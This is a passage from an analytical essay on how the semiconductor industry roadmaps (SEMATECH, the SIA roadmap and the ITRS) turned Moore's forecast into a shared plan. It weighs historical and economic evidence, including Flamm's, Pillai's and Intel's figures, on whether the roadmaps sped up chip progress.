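The formula does not include time. If each doubling of *V* cuts the cost by 30%, the cost falls by 30% a year when *V* doubles every year, but by only about 16% a year when *V* doubles every two years. Even if the learning curve were as inevitable as Rhines believes, a forecast that persuaded firms to build factories sooner could have made costs fall sooner. His evidence is therefore evidence against the idea that Moore's forecast created the trend, but it does not show whether the forecast sped it up.

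Flamm sees no physical reason for the pace. He suggests that until the 1980s Moore's law was a "self-reinforcing expectations mechanism". Each company planned to keep to the schedule because it expected its competitors to, like the two rival chipmakers in the earlier example. If the others had moved more slowly, a different schedule would probably have been more profitable. The 64K episode fits this account well, because firms that left the schedule suffered for it. But Flamm is tentative, and infers what companies believed mostly from how they behaved. Fear of losing customers to a faster rival could have produced the same behaviour even without a shared belief about the date.

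Lécuyer (2020) argues in *Driving Semiconductor Innovation* that Moore designed the law as a tool, which he and his colleagues used to push their engineers, sell Fairchild's and then Intel's chips, and beat other firms. In his view, pursuing the law helped Intel dominate the industry until the mid-2010s. Intel could not keep to the schedule alone because it relied on other companies for materials and manufacturing equipment, so Moore and his closest associates promoted the law throughout the industry. They later helped set up the roadmaps for the same reason.

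Lécuyer is a better source than Flamm on what Intel's managers intended, because he drew on Moore's papers, speeches by Intel's longtime chief executive Andrew Grove, and interviews with people who had worked at Intel. Moore described a similar strategy in Fortune (2002), saying that Intel copied its production methods exactly from one plant to the next. He said this shortened the life of each generation by a couple of years and let the company "set a faster pace of innovation for our competitors to keep up with". He was speaking long after the 1970s, so this is only weak evidence of how Intel behaved then.

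Moore's memories don't fit Lécuyer's account perfectly. If he had designed the law as a competitive tool, he might be expected to remember someone using it in 1975. He told Fortune (2015) that after one successful prediction he had tried to avoid making any more, and for a long time he could not bring himself to say "Moore's law". He may have been modest, or he may have seen the law's uses only after 1975. Intel's use of the law also did not guarantee success. Makimoto describes Intel as by far the leader in 1K DRAM, but Mostek led by the 16K generation.

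Flamm and Lécuyer disagree less than they seem to, because they mostly describe different firms. Flamm's case is strongest for DRAM, where American companies were competing with Japanese ones that had good reason to study the curve. Lécuyer writes mainly about Intel, whose managers could have used the law as a competitive tool while other American firms felt obliged to match Hitachi's next memory chip. Planning documents from Motorola, Texas Instruments or Mostek would help settle how widely firms shared the expectation.

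The historian David Brock compares Moore's law to an act of Congress. In Mody's summary, the industry's leading organisations "legislated" the pace because making a chip requires so many interdependent steps that the firms responsible for them need a common target. That need was growing before 1991. Fairchild and Intel kept their researchers close to the factory floor and left most long-range research to companies such as IBM and RCA. As other chipmakers copied them, more of the work moved to equipment makers, universities and consortia, which could not see one another's plans.

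But before 1991 the industry had no real equivalent of a legislature. The engineers who met after the 4K confusion were trying to agree on specifications, not on a pace for the whole industry. Mody's comparison with economic laws, such as supply and demand, suits the 1980s better. He argues that even chief executives felt bound by Moore's law because they believed their collaborators and competitors were bound by it too. This didn't depend on a formal agreement, and no one had written down what Moore's law required of the companies that made the resists, masks or optics.

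## How did the roadmaps turn the forecast into a shared plan?

In the late 1980s, American chipmakers began to write down what their suppliers would need to do to keep up with Moore's law. Japanese firms had overtaken the American chipmakers, few of which could afford to develop every part of a new manufacturing generation alone. The first roadmap for the whole industry came about five years after the first meetings.

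### From workshops to a roadmap

A military advisory board warned in 1987 that the decline of American chipmaking threatened national security (Flamm, 2009, *Economic Impacts of International R&D Coordination*). The US government decided to pay half of the $200 million annual budget of the SEMATECH consortium. Its future members still had to agree on what it should do, and about 20 of their planners held workshops on this from June 1987 to March 1988.

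William Spencer, who ran SEMATECH in the 1990s, and Thomas Seidel, its chief technical officer, describe these workshops and what followed in *International Technology Roadmaps* (2004). At their first meeting, the planners chose topics for about 30 more meetings, including lithography (the printing of patterns), wafer cleaning and packaging. The lithography group saw that exposure tools took so long to develop that the industry would have to choose one soon if it wanted to print 350-nanometre features by 1993. The group also considered which masks, resists and measuring instruments would have to be ready at the same time as each type of tool. It did not foresee which tool chipmakers would choose. The options included X-rays, but chipmakers eventually printed 350-nanometre features with a light source they already had, which they did not settle on until 1994.

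The next plan set a target about one generation ahead of what forecasts suggested. In April 1991 a federal advisory committee and the White House science office invited nearly 100 people from companies, universities and government to a workshop called MicroTech 2000, and asked whether American firms could have a 120-nanometre manufacturing process by 2000. The participants drew up a timetable for doing it. Many people in the industry agreed that the technology could move faster but questioned whether the extra speed would be worth the money.

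The advisory committee was about to close, so it asked the Semiconductor Industry Association to take over the work. Moore, by then Intel's chairman, led the association's technology committee and chaired a three-day workshop for about 200 people in Irving, Texas, in November 1992. Their roadmap scheduled 120-nanometre features for 2004, four years later than MicroTech 2000 had, because they let feature sizes follow the historical trend. Competing firms presumably found this familiar pace easier to accept than the more ambitious target.

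The roadmap covered five generations over 15 years, up to 2007. Garcia (1997) interviewed four of the people involved and notes in *Introduction to Technology Roadmapping* that a typical product in the industry lasted three years, so 15 years was far beyond most companies' plans. Eleven working groups divided the subject. They circulated drafts before the workshop in Irving, then alternated between separate and joint sessions there, because the lithography group needed input from the wiring and materials groups to settle its figures. At the end, they debated their remaining disagreements in front of everyone.

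The association started the project to help American firms compete with Japanese ones, but when it published the results in 1993, it gave them away worldwide. Free distribution makes sense if the aim is to make the results common knowledge.

### From one number to many requirements

At the top of the roadmap was a short table of overall characteristics. These are some of its rows from 1992, with feature sizes converted to nanometres:

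| Start of production | 1992 | 1995 | 1998 | 2001 | 2004 | 2007 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature size (nm) | 500 | 350 | 250 | 180 | 120 | 100 |
| Bits on a DRAM chip | 16 million | 64 million | 256 million | 1 billion | 4 billion | 16 billion |
| Area of a DRAM chip (mm²) | 132 | 200 | 320 | 500 | 700 | 1,000 |
| Cost of processing 1 cm² of wafer | $4.00 | $3.90 | $3.80 | $3.70 | $3.60 | $3.50 |

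The second row is the familiar expectation of four times the memory every three years. The other rows show where the fourfold increase would come from. Between 1995 and 1998, features shrink from 350 to 250 nanometres, so (350/250)², or 1.96 times as many fit in the same area, and the chip becomes 1.6 times larger. Together these give a factor of 3.1, and designers have to gain the remaining factor of about 1.3 by making each memory cell more compact.

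Each of these factors creates work for somebody else. A larger chip is more likely to contain a fatal defect. If defects land at random, the yield, or share of chips without a fatal defect, is *e*^(−*D*×*A*), where *D* is the number of fatal defects per square centimetre and *A* is the chip's area in square centimetres. When *A* grows by a factor of 1.6, *D* has to fall by the same factor to keep the yield the same. Narrower lines make this harder, because a speck of dust that was once harmless can now break a connection.

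A lithography tool must print 250-nanometre lines and also place each layer accurately on top of the one below, which engineers call overlay. *ITRS-2001 Overview* (Kahng, 2002) cites figures from a later roadmap that allow an overlay error of 65 nanometres when the half-pitch is 180, 45 when it is 130, and 35 when it is 100, or a little over a third of the half-pitch each time. By the same proportion, the 250-nanometre generation could tolerate an error of about 90 nanometres. The exposure tool, the mask and any distortion of the wafer all contribute to that error, so each supplier can use up only part of the 90 nanometres. Someone also has to build an instrument that can measure the error.

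The working groups therefore had to turn one row of the table into several sets of specifications. For lithography alone, *The National Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors* (Semiconductor Industry Association, 1997) has separate charts of possible solutions for exposure tools, resists, masks, defects and measurement.

The 1992 groups also set a budget, and Spencer and Seidel believe they were the first to make production cost a central measure in an industry roadmap. Lithography was allotted 35% of the cost of processing a wafer, metal layers and etching 25%, cleaning 20%, furnaces and implanting 15%, and measurement 5%. Processing cost $4.00 per square centimetre in 1992, so lithography's share was $1.40. If the percentage stayed the same, that share would fall to about $1.23 in 2007. Features would by then be a fifth as wide, so toolmakers would have to print 25 times as many in each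 square centimetre for an eighth less money. A machine that printed accurately but too slowly would not meet the requirement.

The specifications were not always clear enough to build to. Rizvi (1998), of the mask maker Photronics, found in *NTRS critical-level lithography* that the 1997 edition's tolerances for line width and overlay needed more detail and better-defined terms. Two suppliers who interpret a tolerance differently can both meet it and still make parts that do not work together.

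### The assumption of 1994

The association revised the roadmap in 1994. Eight working groups settled most of the figures before almost 300 people met for a day in Boulder, Colorado. The new edition covered the years up to 2010, and its forecast for that year was 70-nanometre features and DRAM chips with 64 billion bits.

Those figures assumed that the number of components would continue to quadruple every three years for another 15 years. Many experts challenged this because keeping up the pace was already extremely difficult. The organisers kept the assumption because, according to Spencer and Seidel, "no expectation or algorithm for slowing was agreed upon".

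The choice made a large difference. If each generation had taken four years instead of three, the same calculation would have given about 12 billion bits in 2010. But the trend already provided a schedule, while experts who expected a slowdown had to say when it would start and how severe it would be, and they might have disagreed.

This was a reasonable way to choose for coordination, because suppliers needed a shared date more than they needed the best private estimate. But readers could easily have mistaken the default for a judgement and thought that all 300 specialists expected 64 billion bits in 2010, when some of them did not. Comparing the table with later chips therefore tests how long a trend lasted more than how well experts could predict.

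The 1997 edition moved several dates forward and was the last that the Americans produced alone. Paolo Gargini, Intel's director of technology strategy and chair of the roadmap committee, told the trade magazine Solid State Technology that comments on the earlier editions had shown that countries and regions had different needs. In April 1998 the association invited Europe, Japan, Korea and Taiwan to join. Under the ITRS, each region's working groups sent representatives to international working groups. The international groups published a full edition every two years from 1999 and updated the tables in between.

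### Yellow and red numbers

Cells in the tables were white where a manufacturable solution existed, yellow where engineers knew of a solution but were still working on it, and red where nobody knew how to meet the requirement. Kahng's slides define a red cell less formally as "something that REQUIRES billions of dollars in R&D investment".

Kyu's *Semiconductor Technology Roadmaps* quotes the 1994 edition, which compared the roadmap to a map of "paved roads of proven technology", rougher roads, footpaths and trails that nobody had blazed. The suggested source of funding also depended on how far away each generation of technology was. Companies would fund the nearest two generations themselves. Companies, universities and government would share the research for the next two, which had competing methods but no proven one. Universities, government laboratories and consortia would lead on the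 fifth.

The colours gave suppliers information that a date alone could not. In the earlier example, the five suppliers could at least see from a yellow cell for resists and a red one for light sources where the doubt lay, and anyone with research money would have a reason to spend it on those problems.

But a red cell in the roadmap's tables could disappear without anyone meeting the original requirement. When the 1997 edition was current, Solid State Technology gave the example of a DRAM memory cell of 0.09 square micrometres, which the roadmap required for the 130-nanometre generation in 2003 and nobody knew how to make. Kyu's table of later revisions shows that the 2001 edition listed that generation as already in production, two years early, but with a memory cell of 0.135 square micrometres, 50% larger than originally required. Anyone who knows only that the industry reached "130 nanometres"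 early will overestimate how closely it followed the roadmap.

### Who acted on the document

The roadmap had no budget and could not assign work. According to Spencer and Seidel, producing it cost about $1 million a year, half of one percent of SEMATECH's budget. Kyu sees it as a guide for decision-makers, much like advice from expert consultants, and notes that it included neither research funding plans nor preferred solutions. Its influence therefore depended on organisations that had money.

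SEMATECH, the most committed of them, adopted the roadmap as its strategic plan and arranged its programmes to match the roadmap's subject areas. *SEMATECH and the national technology roadmap* (Brown, 1995) describes keeping its work aligned with the roadmap as one of the consortium's main goals. The 1992 groups had concluded that the industry was investing too unevenly across manufacturing, design, testing and packaging, and SEMATECH's board responded in 1993 by starting programmes in the neglected areas. Specialists in chip failure from the member companies also used the 1994 edition to derive *The Sematech failure analysis roadmap*, which set out the problems their field would face up to 2007.

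According to Gargini, equipment and materials suppliers also used the long-range projections. Federal agencies drew on the roadmap when setting priorities for semiconductor research. NIST, the government's measurement laboratory, referred to the 1994 edition when describing its own programme.

The Semiconductor Research Corporation brought universities into the plan. The industry association had set it up in the early 1980s to pool companies' money for academic research. The corporation asked grant applicants to show how their work was relevant to the roadmap. Van Lente described this process, in which a promise becomes a requirement. A professor might doubt that anyone would sell a 70-nanometre chip, but she still had to explain what her project would contribute to one. Spencer and Seidel acknowledge that most American universities believed researchers and their students should choose their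 own directions.

Some funders also used the roadmap in a way its organisers had not intended. Owen Williams of Motorola, who had chaired the 1994 coordinating group, called it "a roadmap of needs and requirements, not a roadmap of solutions" in Solid State Technology's *Semiconductor Industry Association Roadmap*. He said that some agencies nevertheless treated the solutions listed in it as the only ones worth funding. When choosing projects, these agencies used a document meant to forecast the pace of progress as a forecast of its direction.

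Most of this testimony comes from people who helped write the roadmap or worked for its sponsors. It is good evidence that SEMATECH reorganised itself and that funders consulted the document, but weaker evidence that the roadmap changed how companies spent their own money.

### How Intel tied its spending to the roadmap

The best evidence on company spending comes from *The coordination of investment in systems of complementary assets* (Miller and O'Leary, 2002), a study of Intel from 1996 to 2000. The two accounting researchers interviewed 33 Intel executives and managers and read internal documents, including the company's manual on capital investment.

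The researchers found that a proposal's backers had to show both a good expected return and a fit with a technology roadmap. Intel's internal roadmap built on the industry's. Managers used the industry roadmap to judge when suppliers would have new equipment and materials, and scheduled their manufacturing processes accordingly. Factory planners and chip designers then scheduled their own work around those processes. Intel's chief executive told the researchers that the company did calculate returns on products, but that "the core decisions are basically technology roadmap decisions".

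Miller and O'Leary estimated what it would have cost Intel if its 250-nanometre process had arrived three months after the Pentium II, the processor designed for it. Intel would have had to make the processor with the older 350-nanometre process, on which each chip took up more silicon. A wafer would have yielded 58 good chips instead of 120, and each would have cost $94 instead of $70. On 20 million chips, the extra $24 comes to $480 million, nearly 6% of Intel's operating income for 1998. The estimate assumes that sales would have stayed the same, but it explains why a profitable company would let a timetable constrain its investments.

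Delays in one part of the system could also delay others. Intel had designed a large processor, code-named Merced, expecting to make it soon on 300-millimetre wafers, which hold more chips than the 200-millimetre ones then in use. In October 1997 Intel's process engineers decided that the equipment for the larger wafers would not be ready for the next generation. "We have outrun the availability of equipment," one manager said. Merced had also grown larger than planned and its design was having problems, so Intel decided that year to postpone it to a later manufacturing process.

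Intel shared parts of its internal roadmap with computer makers and software companies up to two years before a product launch, under confidentiality agreements. Some small software firms were reluctant to invest on Intel's word alone, so Intel also briefed independent analysts. These analysts sold their assessments to the whole industry and would have lost customers if they had just repeated what Intel told them. This helped with the credibility problem Palacio-Vera identified, since a forecaster with something to sell needs someone else to vouch for the forecast.

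Extreme ultraviolet lithography, the 13-nanometre method, shows how a gap in the industry's roadmap could attract money. The 1994 lithography group expected optical methods to be replaced eventually, but had no preferred successor. Miller and O'Leary describe extreme ultraviolet light, electron beams and X-rays as competing candidates for features of 100 nanometres and below. In 1997 Intel, AMD and Motorola formed a private consortium that put $250 million into extreme ultraviolet research at three US government laboratories.

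Miller and O'Leary interpret such investments as a way of "repairing" the roadmap. If no successor to optical lithography appeared, the rest of the timetable, including the factories and processors Intel was planning for those years, would be worth much less to the company. Intel therefore had reason to pay for a technology it did not intend to build or sell, and so did AMD, its direct competitor in processors. Intel's chief executive explained that companies could share the cost of a better exposure tool because their real secrets lay in how each combined such tools into a complete process.

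The roadmap identified the need to replace optical lithography, but the three companies chose which candidate to fund with their $250 million. The forecast that chipmakers would need a replacement at around 100 nanometres was influential but inaccurate. Engineers kept improving optical lithography for much longer than planned, and chipmakers did not use extreme ultraviolet light in volume production until about 2019.

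### Who controlled the plan, and why it was legal

Lécuyer calls the arrangement an "innovation cartel" that Intel steered. Moore, of Intel, chaired the 1992 workshop, and his colleague Gargini later chaired the roadmap committee. Intel could also get the dates changed. In 1994 its executives calculated that a new generation every two years would probably be more profitable for Intel than one every three. Miller and O'Leary report that the executives negotiated with the other SEMATECH members and with suppliers, and that the 1997 edition included a faster schedule.

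However, Intel needed the others to agree, and some of them wanted the same thing. Flamm describes a two-year interval as an explicit aim of SEMATECH's strategy under Spencer. Motorola's Williams led the 1994 revision, which kept the three-year interval. Intel also did not get 300-millimetre wafers in time for Merced, despite its influence over the document. "Steered" seems fair in the sense that Intel had more say than anyone else, but not in the sense that it could set dates and expect suppliers to meet them.

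The word "cartel" can mislead, because an ordinary cartel restricts output to keep prices high. Chipmakers could have used the roadmap similarly, by agreeing to introduce new generations more slowly and spread the cost of each over more years. Flamm reports repeated calls to do this to improve profits, but by 2009 nothing had come of them, because no firm wanted to slow down while its rivals might not. The roadmap could help companies coordinate on going faster, since each gained from the others' work, but not on slowing down. A fast pace was also easier for Intel than for smaller chipmakers, who had to pay for new factories out of much lower sales.

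Competitors who meet to agree on what to develop, and when, would normally interest antitrust authorities. In the United States, the National Cooperative Research Act of 1984 gave them partial protection. Courts could not treat a joint research venture as illegal in itself and had to weigh its benefits against any harm to competition. A venture that had registered with the government and lost a lawsuit had to pay only the actual damages, not triple. Flamm believes this protection allowed the roadmaps to flourish, partly because other countries tended to follow the American lead on antitrust.

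The act covered research and development. It did not let rivals agree on prices or output. Working groups could safely discuss when the industry would need a resist for 250-nanometre lines, but discussing how many chips each company hoped to sell would have been much riskier. Kyu criticises the roadmaps for paying so little attention to markets. A company's own planners would have wanted sales forecasts next to the technical ones, but competitors writing a plan together had a legal reason to leave them out.

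## How much of the progress did the forecasts produce?

SEMATECH, Intel and several research funders planned around the roadmaps, but that does not prove that the roadmaps made chips improve faster. A company can schedule its work by a forecast and finish no sooner than it would have without one. The trend is older than Moore's forecast, so the evidence to look for is a change in its pace. The clearest change came in the 1990s, when the interval between technology nodes fell from about three years to about two.

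### The 1994 roadmap against the record

The 1994 edition kept the three-year interval. Spencer and Seidel reproduce its timetable, which can be compared with two sets of later dates:

| Node | Date in the 1994 roadmap | Arrival according to Flamm | Intel's process according to Kyu |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 nm | 1998 | 1997 | January 1998 |
| 180 nm | 2001 | 1999 | October 1999 |
| 130 nm | 2004 | 2001 | July 2001 |

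By Flamm's dates, the three nodes arrived one, two and three years ahead of the roadmap's timetable. All three errors came from one mistake about the pace. The roadmap allowed three years for each generation, but the industry took two, so each generation added a year to the error.

The first error is also debatable. Kyu and Pillai's *A Model of Technological Progress in the Microprocessor Industry* both give dates for Intel's 250-nanometre process that put it on schedule. The sources agree by 2001, though the 130-nanometre generation arrived with a larger memory cell than the roadmap by then required, so it was somewhat less early than it seems from its name.

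Most of the dates in the 1994 timetable turned out to be wrong, so it was not self-fulfilling, though it may still have been influential.

It is not obvious how a forecast of a three-year interval could lead to a two-year one. In the earlier model, if firms move towards the forecast, the actual interval falls between the published one and the one the industry would have managed with no forecast. A published interval of three years could then produce an actual interval of two only if the industry would otherwise have taken less than two. That would mean the roadmap slowed the industry down, which hardly anyone believes.

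A more plausible explanation is that firms treated the published date as a mark to beat. A chipmaker can see from the date when its rivals expect to be ready, so it gains no lead by arriving on time. Suppose every firm tries to beat the published interval by a year. If they succeed, every forecast is a year too long. But if no firm can complete a generation in less than two years, forecasts of two and three years both lead to a two-year interval, and the two-year forecast is correct.

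The later editions fit this account fairly well. The 1997 edition brought the 180-nanometre node forward to 1999, and it arrived that year. It also scheduled 130 nanometres for 2003, and the industry got there two years early. Flamm reports that the 1999 edition called for a return to three years between nodes, which chipmakers ignored. The next editions postponed that return until after 2005, and in 2009 Flamm found that firms were still introducing nodes every two years. Chipmakers evidently took more notice of the roadmap when it sped up the schedule than when it slowed it down.

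The 1999 date for 180 nanometres is the best candidate for a self-fulfilling forecast, but the 1997 edition of the roadmap probably came too late to contribute much to it. Toolmakers have to start so early that their work must already have been well advanced when that edition appeared. The faster schedule that Intel had negotiated beforehand may have been partly self-fulfilling.

### When the speed-up began

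The forecasts could have produced the two-year interval only if they came before it, and the sources disagree about when it began. According to *Measuring Moore's Law* (Flamm, 2018), the roadmaps originally dated its start to 1995, but editions after 2004 changed the date to 1998. Flamm finds the case for the mid-1990s more persuasive.

If the pace quickened in 1998, it did so just after the 1997 roadmap called for a faster pace. If it quickened in 1995, the only roadmaps in print were those of 1992 and 1994, which projected three years between chip generations. SEMATECH's own strategy had aimed for two years since 1992, so a mid-1990s start would suggest that the consortium's goal, and the meetings and projects that served it, mattered more than the published forecast.

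Intel's history complicates this further. The company left the DRAM business in 1985 to concentrate on processors, and its manufacturing fell behind. Flamm compares when Intel and the DRAM makers first used each node, and finds Intel two years behind in 1989, three in 1991, one in 1995 and level in 1997. To catch up, Intel moved to new nodes every two years while the rest of the industry still took about three.

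Intel could close that gap without toolmakers inventing machines any sooner, because the DRAM makers were already using the new generation of tools. Some of the acceleration in microprocessors was therefore Intel catching up. That cannot explain the pace after 1997, when Intel was no longer behind but stayed on a cycle of roughly two years.

### What a faster cycle did to costs

Flamm's 2004 paper calculates how much a shorter interval between nodes should matter. A component's cost is the cost of processing a square centimetre of good silicon, multiplied by the area the component occupies. The cost per square centimetre stayed roughly constant over the long run, because larger wafers and better yields offset more expensive processing. The finer lines of a new node halve the area, and better designs, such as three-dimensional memory cells, multiply it by a further factor *K*.

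Each node therefore multiplies the cost per component by *K*/2. If a node takes *T* years, the cost falls each year by

*1 − (K/2)*^(1/*T*)

DRAM chips had historically grown by a factor of about 1.4 per generation instead of the 2 that finer lines alone would imply, which makes *K* about 0.7:

| Value of *K* | Annual fall in cost, three-year cycle | Annual fall in cost, two-year cycle |
|---|---|---|
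| 1 (no help from design) | 21% | 29% |
| 0.7 (DRAM's history) | 30% | 41% |
| 0.5 (chips stop growing) | 37% | 50% |

Over six years, a three-year cycle gives two new generations and a two-year cycle gives three. If costs fell 30% a year on the three-year cycle, a component that cost a dollar at the start would cost about 12 cents at the end. If they fell 41% a year on the two-year cycle, it would cost about 4 cents.

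The figure of 30% agrees with how DRAM prices changed between 1974 and 1995. Flamm admits this is not very surprising, since the value of *K* came from DRAM chips, although the price data did not depend on *K*.

The calculation fits the late 1990s much less well. DRAM prices, adjusted for quality, fell by 64% a year from the end of 1995 to the end of 1998, and Intel's microprocessor prices fell by 62% a year from the end of 1995 to the end of 1999. A two-year cycle accounts for a fall of 41% a year. Flamm concluded that much of the rest came from temporary causes, including swings in demand and fiercer competition. He correctly expected prices to fall more slowly afterwards.

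*K* can also be larger than 1. Figures Intel published in 2015 imply that the average area per transistor in its processors shrank by 38% with each node from 130 to 22 nanometres. Finer lines should have shrunk it by 50%, but it shrank less, mainly because the wiring had become more complicated. The 38% reduction corresponds to a *K* of 1.24. If processing costs were constant, a two-year cycle would then cut the cost of a transistor by 21% a year and a three-year cycle by 15%, so the faster cycle would add about six percentage points to the annual reduction instead of eleven.

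### How much of the price fall to credit

Flamm made the most direct estimate of what the speed-up achieved, for microprocessors in the late 1990s. By that estimate, about half of the decline in quality-adjusted price (roughly what a buyer pays for a given level of performance) came from cheaper manufacturing, and the other half from everything else, including better designs. The move to a two-year cycle accounted for between one-sixth and one-third of the manufacturing half, or roughly 8% to 17% of the whole decline.

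The upper figure can be reconstructed from the cycle lengths. An industry on a two-year cycle advances half a node a year, and one on a three-year cycle advances a third of a node. The difference is a sixth of a node a year, which is a third of the faster rate. The lower figure would fit a period in which the faster cycle applied only about two-fifths of the time.

The effect of these small shares compounds over time. By Flamm's figures, quality-adjusted microprocessor prices fell by 62% a year from 1995 to 1999. Without 8% to 17% of that decline (measured in logarithms so that it compounds correctly), prices would have fallen by 55% to 59% a year, and the same performance would have cost between 40% and 90% more after four years.

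The 8% to 17% figure may overstate the roadmap's effect, because using it to measure that effect credits the roadmap with the entire speed-up. It may also understate the effect, because Flamm's method counts only the lower cost of each transistor. Smaller transistors also switched faster, and cheap transistors encouraged designers to try things that were once too expensive.

The estimate could also be too low because it compares the two-year cycle with a steady three-year cycle. Many experts in 1994 thought that even three years would be very hard to sustain. Without a roadmap, the suppliers' schedules might have diverged and the interval might have grown beyond three years.

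Let *B* be the number of years each node would have taken without the roadmap. The roadmap's share of the manufacturing improvement is then 1 − 2/*B*, and its share of the total price decline is half of that:

| Interval without the roadmap | Share of the manufacturing improvement | Share of the total price decline |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 0% | 0% |
| 2.5 years | 20% | 10% |
| 3 years | 33% | 17% |
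| 4 years | 50% | 25% |

Nobody has observed *B*, and most disagreements about the roadmap's importance come from different guesses about it. Someone who thinks competition would have forced a two-year cycle anyway should give the roadmap no credit for the pace, while someone who thinks hundreds of suppliers could never have stayed coordinated without a common timetable might give it a quarter or more of the credit.

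The late 1990s were also an unusually good time for processor design, which makes manufacturing look less important. By the mid-2000s, when overheating had made it difficult to run processors much faster, Flamm attributed the vast majority of the continuing price decline to manufacturing. The same change from three years to two could then account for up to about a third of the total decline.

### Competition, profit margins and demand

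In the 1990s Korean firms became major chipmakers, and Taiwanese firms were growing fast. Flamm thinks that introducing new technology sooner was a logical response to this competition for American companies, with or without a roadmap.

But competition from Japan was also intense in the 1980s, and the interval stayed at around three years. Rivalry explains why a chipmaker would want the next generation of tools early, but it explains less well why many separate companies had all those tools ready at about the same time. Something else probably changed too, though it could have been that the equipment industry grew larger and more skilled, rather than the roadmap.

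Shrinking profit margins are a different kind of rival explanation, because they lower prices without changing the technology. If a chip's price falls from twice its cost to one and a half times its cost, buyers pay a quarter less for the same chip. Aizcorbe (2002), in *Why Are Semiconductor Prices Falling So Fast?*, found that Intel's margins on microprocessors shrank substantially. Flamm's estimate includes any effect of shrinking margins in the half of the price decline that did not come from manufacturing.

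Shrinking margins lowered prices without improving chips, and they cannot explain why nodes arrived sooner. The faster cycle therefore accounts for a larger share of the technical progress than of the price decline. If margins accounted for a fifth of the price decline, for example, Flamm's 8% to 17% of the decline would become 10% to 21% of the technical progress.

Pillai avoids the problem by measuring how fast processors ran instead of what they cost. Using data on 453 Intel processors, Pillai found that performance grew by 28% a year from 1971 to 1989 and by 50% a year from 1990 to 2000. The study splits this growth into how quickly equipment makers produced tools for smaller transistors and how efficiently Intel turned extra transistors into speed. Between the two periods, the equipment makers' part rose by a factor of 2.13 and Intel's by 1.24. Pillai concludes that the equipment makers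 were overwhelmingly responsible for the faster growth.

But the two factors multiply to 2.64, while performance growth sped up by a factor of only 1.79. Pillai suggests that Intel may have adopted tools late in the earlier period. A simpler explanation may be that Pillai assumes every new generation of equipment shrank transistors by the same proportion, but by the study's own averages, each generation shrank them to 0.6 of their former size before 1990 and to 0.7 afterwards. Intel was therefore taking smaller steps more often. After adjusting for this, the rate of shrinking rose by a factor of about 1.45, which multiplied by 1.24 gives roughly the observed 1.79.

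Equipment still accounts for more than half of the acceleration in the adjusted figures. A roadmap for toolmakers should have had its effect there, but the result doesn't explain why toolmakers sped up. Pillai mentions coordination through SEMATECH as a possible cause and leaves the question to further research.

Pillai also takes the three-year forecasts of the 1990s as evidence that the acceleration surprised the industry. This is a little too strong, since the 1997 edition of the roadmap brought dates forward. A roadmap that failed to foresee the acceleration could still have contributed to it if its detailed requirements helped toolmakers coordinate and they then worked faster than the timetable.

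The internet boom is another possible cause. Pillai rejects it because, in the model, higher demand makes Intel buy new equipment more often but in smaller steps, which leaves the average rate of progress unchanged. But the model assumes a fixed rate of innovation by toolmakers, so strong demand cannot raise it. Real toolmakers with full order books could afford more research, so the boom could have sped up their innovation.

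### Learning and research spending

The learning curve, which ties costs to total output, is harder to distinguish from a timetable. Suppose that the total number of components ever made grows at a steady rate *g*, so that *V* = *V*₀ × *e*^(*gt*). Putting this into the earlier formula for the learning curve gives

*c = a × V₀*^(−*b*) *× e*^(−*bgt*)

If output grows at a steady rate, cost falls exponentially over time in the same way whether an industry is learning from experience or keeping to a schedule.

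We can distinguish the two explanations only when the pace changes. Learning could speed up cost reductions from a three-year cycle to a two-year cycle only if the growth rate of total output rose by half. For example, total output that had been doubling every 18 months would have to start doubling every 12.

Pillai doubts that learning caused the acceleration, because most learning happens within one generation of equipment, as a factory gets used to new machines and its yield improves. Pillai also cites a finding that the average cost of making an Intel processor, over the product's whole life, rose by about 4% between 1993 and 1999. This is good evidence against learning on Intel's own production lines, but weaker evidence against learning by the toolmakers, whose experience would have shown up as better machines.

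Rising investment may explain how the industry kept up an exponential trend. According to Kyu, the cost of a chip factory doubled every four years and reached $14 billion in 2015. Nothing guaranteed that companies would keep paying so much more for each generation. More money for research might also have sped up progress with or without a published roadmap.

But the roadmap also influenced some of the spending by showing companies where money was needed, as when Intel, AMD and Motorola paid for research on extreme ultraviolet light. A study that compared only periods with equal research spending would therefore miss part of the roadmap's effect, while one that ignored spending might credit the roadmap with the effects of money that came from booming computer sales.

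The policies also overlapped in time, so their effects are hard to separate. Flamm (2014), in *Causes and Economic Consequences of Diminishing Rates of Technical Innovation*, concludes that public research funding, the consortia and the international roadmap "played some role" in the acceleration, but does not estimate how much each contributed. Schaller (2001), in *Technological innovation in the semiconductor industry*, calls the roadmap one important part of a broader industrial arrangement.

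### Progress before the roadmaps

A useful comparison would be a technology that improved exponentially without a roadmap. Chips themselves were one until 1992. By Flamm's estimates, quality-adjusted prices fell at these annual rates:

| Period | DRAM | Microprocessors |
|---|---|---|
| 1975 to 1985 | 40% | 38% |
| 1985 to 1994 | 20% | 27% |

In the first decade, new nodes arrived only about every three years, but DRAM prices fell almost as fast as would be expected from a two-year cycle. Flamm suggests that better manufacturing in Japan may have cut the cost of processing silicon then. Whatever the cause, the industry improved at a rapid exponential rate without an official timetable.

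The comparison has limits. Early chips needed fewer specialised suppliers, so a roadmap would have had less to coordinate. DRAM makers also shared an unwritten expectation of a new generation every three years, so the earlier period had informal forecasts, though no formal ones.

Companies would have had good reasons to shrink transistors even without a forecast. The Shape of Code blog post *Moore's law was a socially constructed project* describes two. A manufacturer can fit more chips on each wafer, and its customers get transistors that use less power. The post reproduces estimates in which a wafer made at the 65-nanometre node sells for 17% more than one made at 90 nanometres, while the price of an equivalent chip falls by 41%. With savings like that, a firm can choose smaller transistors without a forecast, though it may still need to know when its suppliers will be ready.

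The same post points out that when engineers drew circuits by hand, doubling the number of transistors on a chip meant roughly doubling the number of engineers. It estimates that without design software, which spread in the 1980s, chips would have stopped at about 150,000 transistors. A timetable could not have got the industry past that limit without the software.

### The missing test

No econometric study appears to have measured how the roadmaps affected the pace of progress. Kyu writes that their impact on technology and business "had not been well studied". Pillai's model comes closest, but it has no variable for the roadmap. One reason for the lack of studies is that every important chipmaker and toolmaker could read the same document, so there is no obvious comparison group of similar firms without access to it.

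Flamm, an economist, has become more confident over time that coordination sped up innovation. In 2004 Flamm thought it "may be impossible to determine" how much of the speedup came from coordination itself and how much came simply from suppliers responding to a faster target announced by a group of large customers. By 2009 Flamm thought the roadmap seemed to have changed the pace of innovation, and in 2018 wrote that coordination had "apparently succeeded" in raising it.

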